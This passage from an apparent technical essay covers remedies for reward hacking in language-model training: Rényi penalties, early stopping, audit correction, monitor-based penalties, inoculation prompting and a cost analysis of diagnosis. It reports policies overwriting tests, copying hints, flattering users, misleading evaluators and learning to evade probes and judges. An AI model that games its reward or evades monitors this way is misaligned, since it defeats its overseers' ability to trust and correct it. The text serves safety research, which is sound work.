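Even the restriction on distance loses its value if the proxy has a heavy tail, because a policy can then earn an enormous score at almost no cost in KL. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α greater than 1:

1/(α − 1) × log(average over y from π₀ of [π(y)/π₀(y)]^α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders raise the ratio of the two probabilities to a higher power, so they penalize an output much more heavily when the new policy produces it far more often than the base policy does.

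In the earlier example, the policy draws 1% of its answers from a region that the base policy reaches once in a billion answers. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5. If the policy instead targets scores a thousand times higher, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats while the Rényi divergence rises to about 18.4. Replacing KL with Rényi divergence therefore closes the loophole, because the divergence then rises as the policy targets more extreme outputs.

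The best policy under each kind of limit also treats high scores differently. With KL, an output's base probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its proxy reward. With a Rényi limit, the multiplier is proportional to

max(r − m, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where m is a threshold that depends on the limit. Suppose β = 1 and m = 1. KL multiplies the probability of an output scoring 10 by about 1,100 times as much as that of an output scoring 3. A Rényi limit of order 2 multiplies it by only 4.5 times as much, and one of order 3 by 2.1 times. This is not a fixed cap, but it stops a few huge scores from dominating. One side effect is that the ideal policy never produces outputs that score below m.

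A heavier tail requires a higher order. If the probability of a score above x falls as 1/x³, any order above 1.5 keeps the average proxy reward finite. If it falls as 1/x^1.5, the order must be above 3.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 prevented the collapse that occurred under a KL penalty, and the score from the stronger reward model typically rose and then levelled off. The same contrast appeared when a policy attacked a real reward model. However, the main experiments used a coefficient of 1 for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi penalties therefore restrained the policy more, which may explain part of the benefit.

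The KL runs collapsed only after the researchers made the tail heavy, so this remedy depends on a diagnosis. Developers who find a heavy tail can also try capping the reward, which is simpler.

### Stopping when the trusted score peaks

The best argument against diagnosis is that developers can handle all the cases above by tracking a trusted score and keeping the checkpoint where it peaks. Under pure noise the trusted score keeps rising, so this rule doesn't end training early. If true reward declines, the rule ends training even if developers don't know why.

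Early stopping has two drawbacks. The best of many checkpoints may have scored highest partly by luck, so developers should score it again on new prompts. The larger drawback is that stopping early gives up the improvement that a repaired reward would have allowed. In CHERRL, for example, stopping when hacking began would have kept only what the policy had learned by then, whereas training without the bonus could continue to the end.

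Stopping also doesn't remove any reward-seeking the policy has already learned. The checkpoint with the best trusted score can already be reward-seeking, and it may then behave worse under a different grader. But for a developer who only wants a good model from the current run, it is hard to find a better rule.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues' own remedy is meant to repair the run instead of stopping it, again without identifying the mechanism. They first prove that the record of an RLVR run isn't enough to tell which accepted answers are wrong. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers changes neither the verifier's verdicts nor any update to the policy. No method that uses only this record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. Developers also need *audits*, which establish whether particular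 accepted answers are correct.

Their method, projected audit correction, works in three steps:

1. Use the audited errors to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more common.
2. Remove the part of that change that would also affect the overall acceptance rate.
3. Push the policy in the opposite direction while ordinary training continues.

If the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

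acceptance rate = rate of correct answers + rate of accepted errors

The correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment, so any reduction it makes in accepted errors produces an equal increase in correct answers.

The guarantee requires that the verifier never reject a correct answer, that the audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces, and that the correction be stronger than the pressure the verifier's rewards put on the policy to make those errors. If D is an upper limit on that pressure and s is the strength of the correction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong eventually falls to at most about D/(4s). With D = 0.4 and s = 1, this limit is 10%, and doubling s halves it.

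The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The first row of the table describes the starting point shared by all five runs, and the other rows give averages over those runs on test prompts.

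| Training | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With correction but without step 2, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run instead of 293. To make up for the skipped audits, the method counts each audited error four times. Step 2 sped up learning but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with step 2 and 65.6% without it. For a long run, just penalizing audited errors may therefore be enough.

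These results are striking, but the task was easy to correct. The researchers had already trained the model both on correct solutions and on copied hints, so the correction mainly had to switch the model from one learned behaviour to the other.

The method can be used without knowing why the verifier accepts an error, but the reason affects whether the method's conditions hold. It suits causal failure best, because a single habit like copying a hint gives the audits a clear direction to oppose. Random errors usually include rejections of correct answers, which break the first condition. The errors in the MBPP tests took many forms, so a few audits would give only a weak direction, although those errors did little harm. In extreme-value failure, new errors keep appearing as the policy changes, so the audits must continue throughout training. An adversarial policy might learn to fool the auditors,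 as the policies in Wen and colleagues' study learned to mislead human evaluators.

Developers can start auditing without diagnosing the cause of overoptimization, but they need a diagnosis to judge how many audits to run and whether to trust the result. They also need another trusted score that is kept out of training, because audits that guide training no longer provide an independent check.

### Using monitors during training

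An automatic monitor that looks for hacking is a cheaper substitute for audits, which need correct labels. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several ways of using one in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings with loopholes: programming tasks where the policy could overwrite the tests, medical questions where agreeing with the patient earned partial credit, and biographies where adding details could count for more than accuracy. The monitors were either language-model judges or *probes*, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity.

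Simply penalizing flagged programs did not stop most runs from learning to hack, and the final policies solved fewer problems than those trained without the loophole. The researchers then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

A monitor with random errors can work if it makes the expected reward for hacking lower than for honest attempts. A hack earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it, so with 90% accuracy its expected reward was 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and sometimes drew a false penalty, for an expected reward of about 1.25. Honest attempts have the higher expected reward whenever the monitor is more than about 83% accurate. Accuracy stays constant when errors are random, but a real monitor's accuracy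 can fall as the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges by 30–34%. The type of error therefore matters for the remedy as well as for the original reward.

Stronger penalties prevented more hacking, but with probes they also led to more evasion. In the most heavily penalized set-up, 40% of runs ended with policies that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped policies from changing their internal activity to evade the probe, though some still learned to hack. Dropping outputs brought no benefit when judges flagged them.

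Training on easier problems reduced reward hacking without any monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hard programming tasks learned to hack, compared with 60% on the easiest set. This remedy needs no diagnosis, and it makes sense because a policy that can earn reward by solving the problems has less to gain from a loophole.

When Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and a more capable judge, hacking on the medical questions fell to the level seen in training without the loophole, without reducing performance. In the biography task, the judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but a probe with similar improvements reduced it by only 9. Wong and colleagues nonetheless conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without losing some performance. The study used one small model, and larger models may be better at evading monitors.

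### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, makes sense only if the policy can to some extent recognise its own behaviour as cheating. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that this almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed from learning to hack, and that Anthropic already uses it to train Claude. The instruction changes what the model learns from its own hacking but doesn't correct the proxy, so it can't fix noise, extreme values or a preference for long answers.

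According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that the opposite instruction, a strict prompt against hacking, made models more likely to sabotage and lie when used during training. This seems to conflict with Kouremetis's finding that a strict prompt sharply reduced cheating, but that study tested models after training. During training, a model that hacks despite a prohibition also earns reward for breaking rules.

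In a statement about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a more direct remedy, which is to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Developers must find the faulty environment to do this, but they don't need to decide which of Garrabrant's labels fits it. Anthropic also acknowledges that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and calls the field "unsettled science". MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) covered the company's continuing work on the problem in October.

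### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Whether a diagnosis is worth making depends on how much harm the wrong remedy would do. Suppose a run's trusted score has started to fall, and the developer suspects that the reward model either lacks labels for the current outputs or rewards length. The invented figures below give the change in the final trusted score compared with keeping the best checkpoint, minus the cost of the remedy in the same units.

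| Remedy | Labels are missing | Length is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Collect fresh labels | +6 | −1 |
| Remove length from the reward | −3 | +5 |

If labels are missing, choosing the wrong remedy costs 9 points compared with the right one. If length is the problem, it costs 6. Let p be the probability that labels are missing. Then

fresh labels: 6p − (1 − p) = 7p − 1

removing length: −3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 8p

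The two are equal at p = 0.4, so the developer should remove length only if they are at least 60% sure that length is the cause.

If the two causes are equally likely and there is no further evidence, fresh labels are the better choice, with an expected gain of 2.5 points. Suppose running a diagnostic test reduces the gain by 1 point, and the test is right with probability a, whichever cause is real. Choosing the remedy from its result gains 7.5a − 2 points on average before that reduction, so the test is worth running only if a is at least about 0.73. A test that is right 90% of the time meets this threshold, but one that is right 70% of the time does not. Automatic diagnosis may not be accurate enough yet, since half the detectors that raised an alert in one CHERRL run identified the wrong feature.

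The value of a test also depends on what the developer already believes. If the developer is already 90% sure that labels are missing, even a perfect test would add only 0.6 points, fewer than running the test would lose.

The developer can also skip the test by collecting fresh labels first and, if the trusted score doesn't improve, going back to the best checkpoint and removing length. With even odds, this gains 6 points half the time and −1 + 5 = 4 points the other half, for an average of 5. A perfect diagnostic test would gain 5.5 points, minus 1 for the test itself, leaving 4.5. Trying the less risky remedy first is therefore better than diagnosis here, as long as the developer has time for two attempts and can tell when the first one fails.

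That second condition is the reason to diagnose suspected adversarial behaviour before treating it. A penalty can teach a policy to evade its monitor, as it did in Wong and colleagues' runs, and a developer who relied on that monitor could mistake the evasion for success. Collecting unneeded labels wastes some money, but penalizing an adversarial policy may hide the evidence developers need to choose a better remedy.
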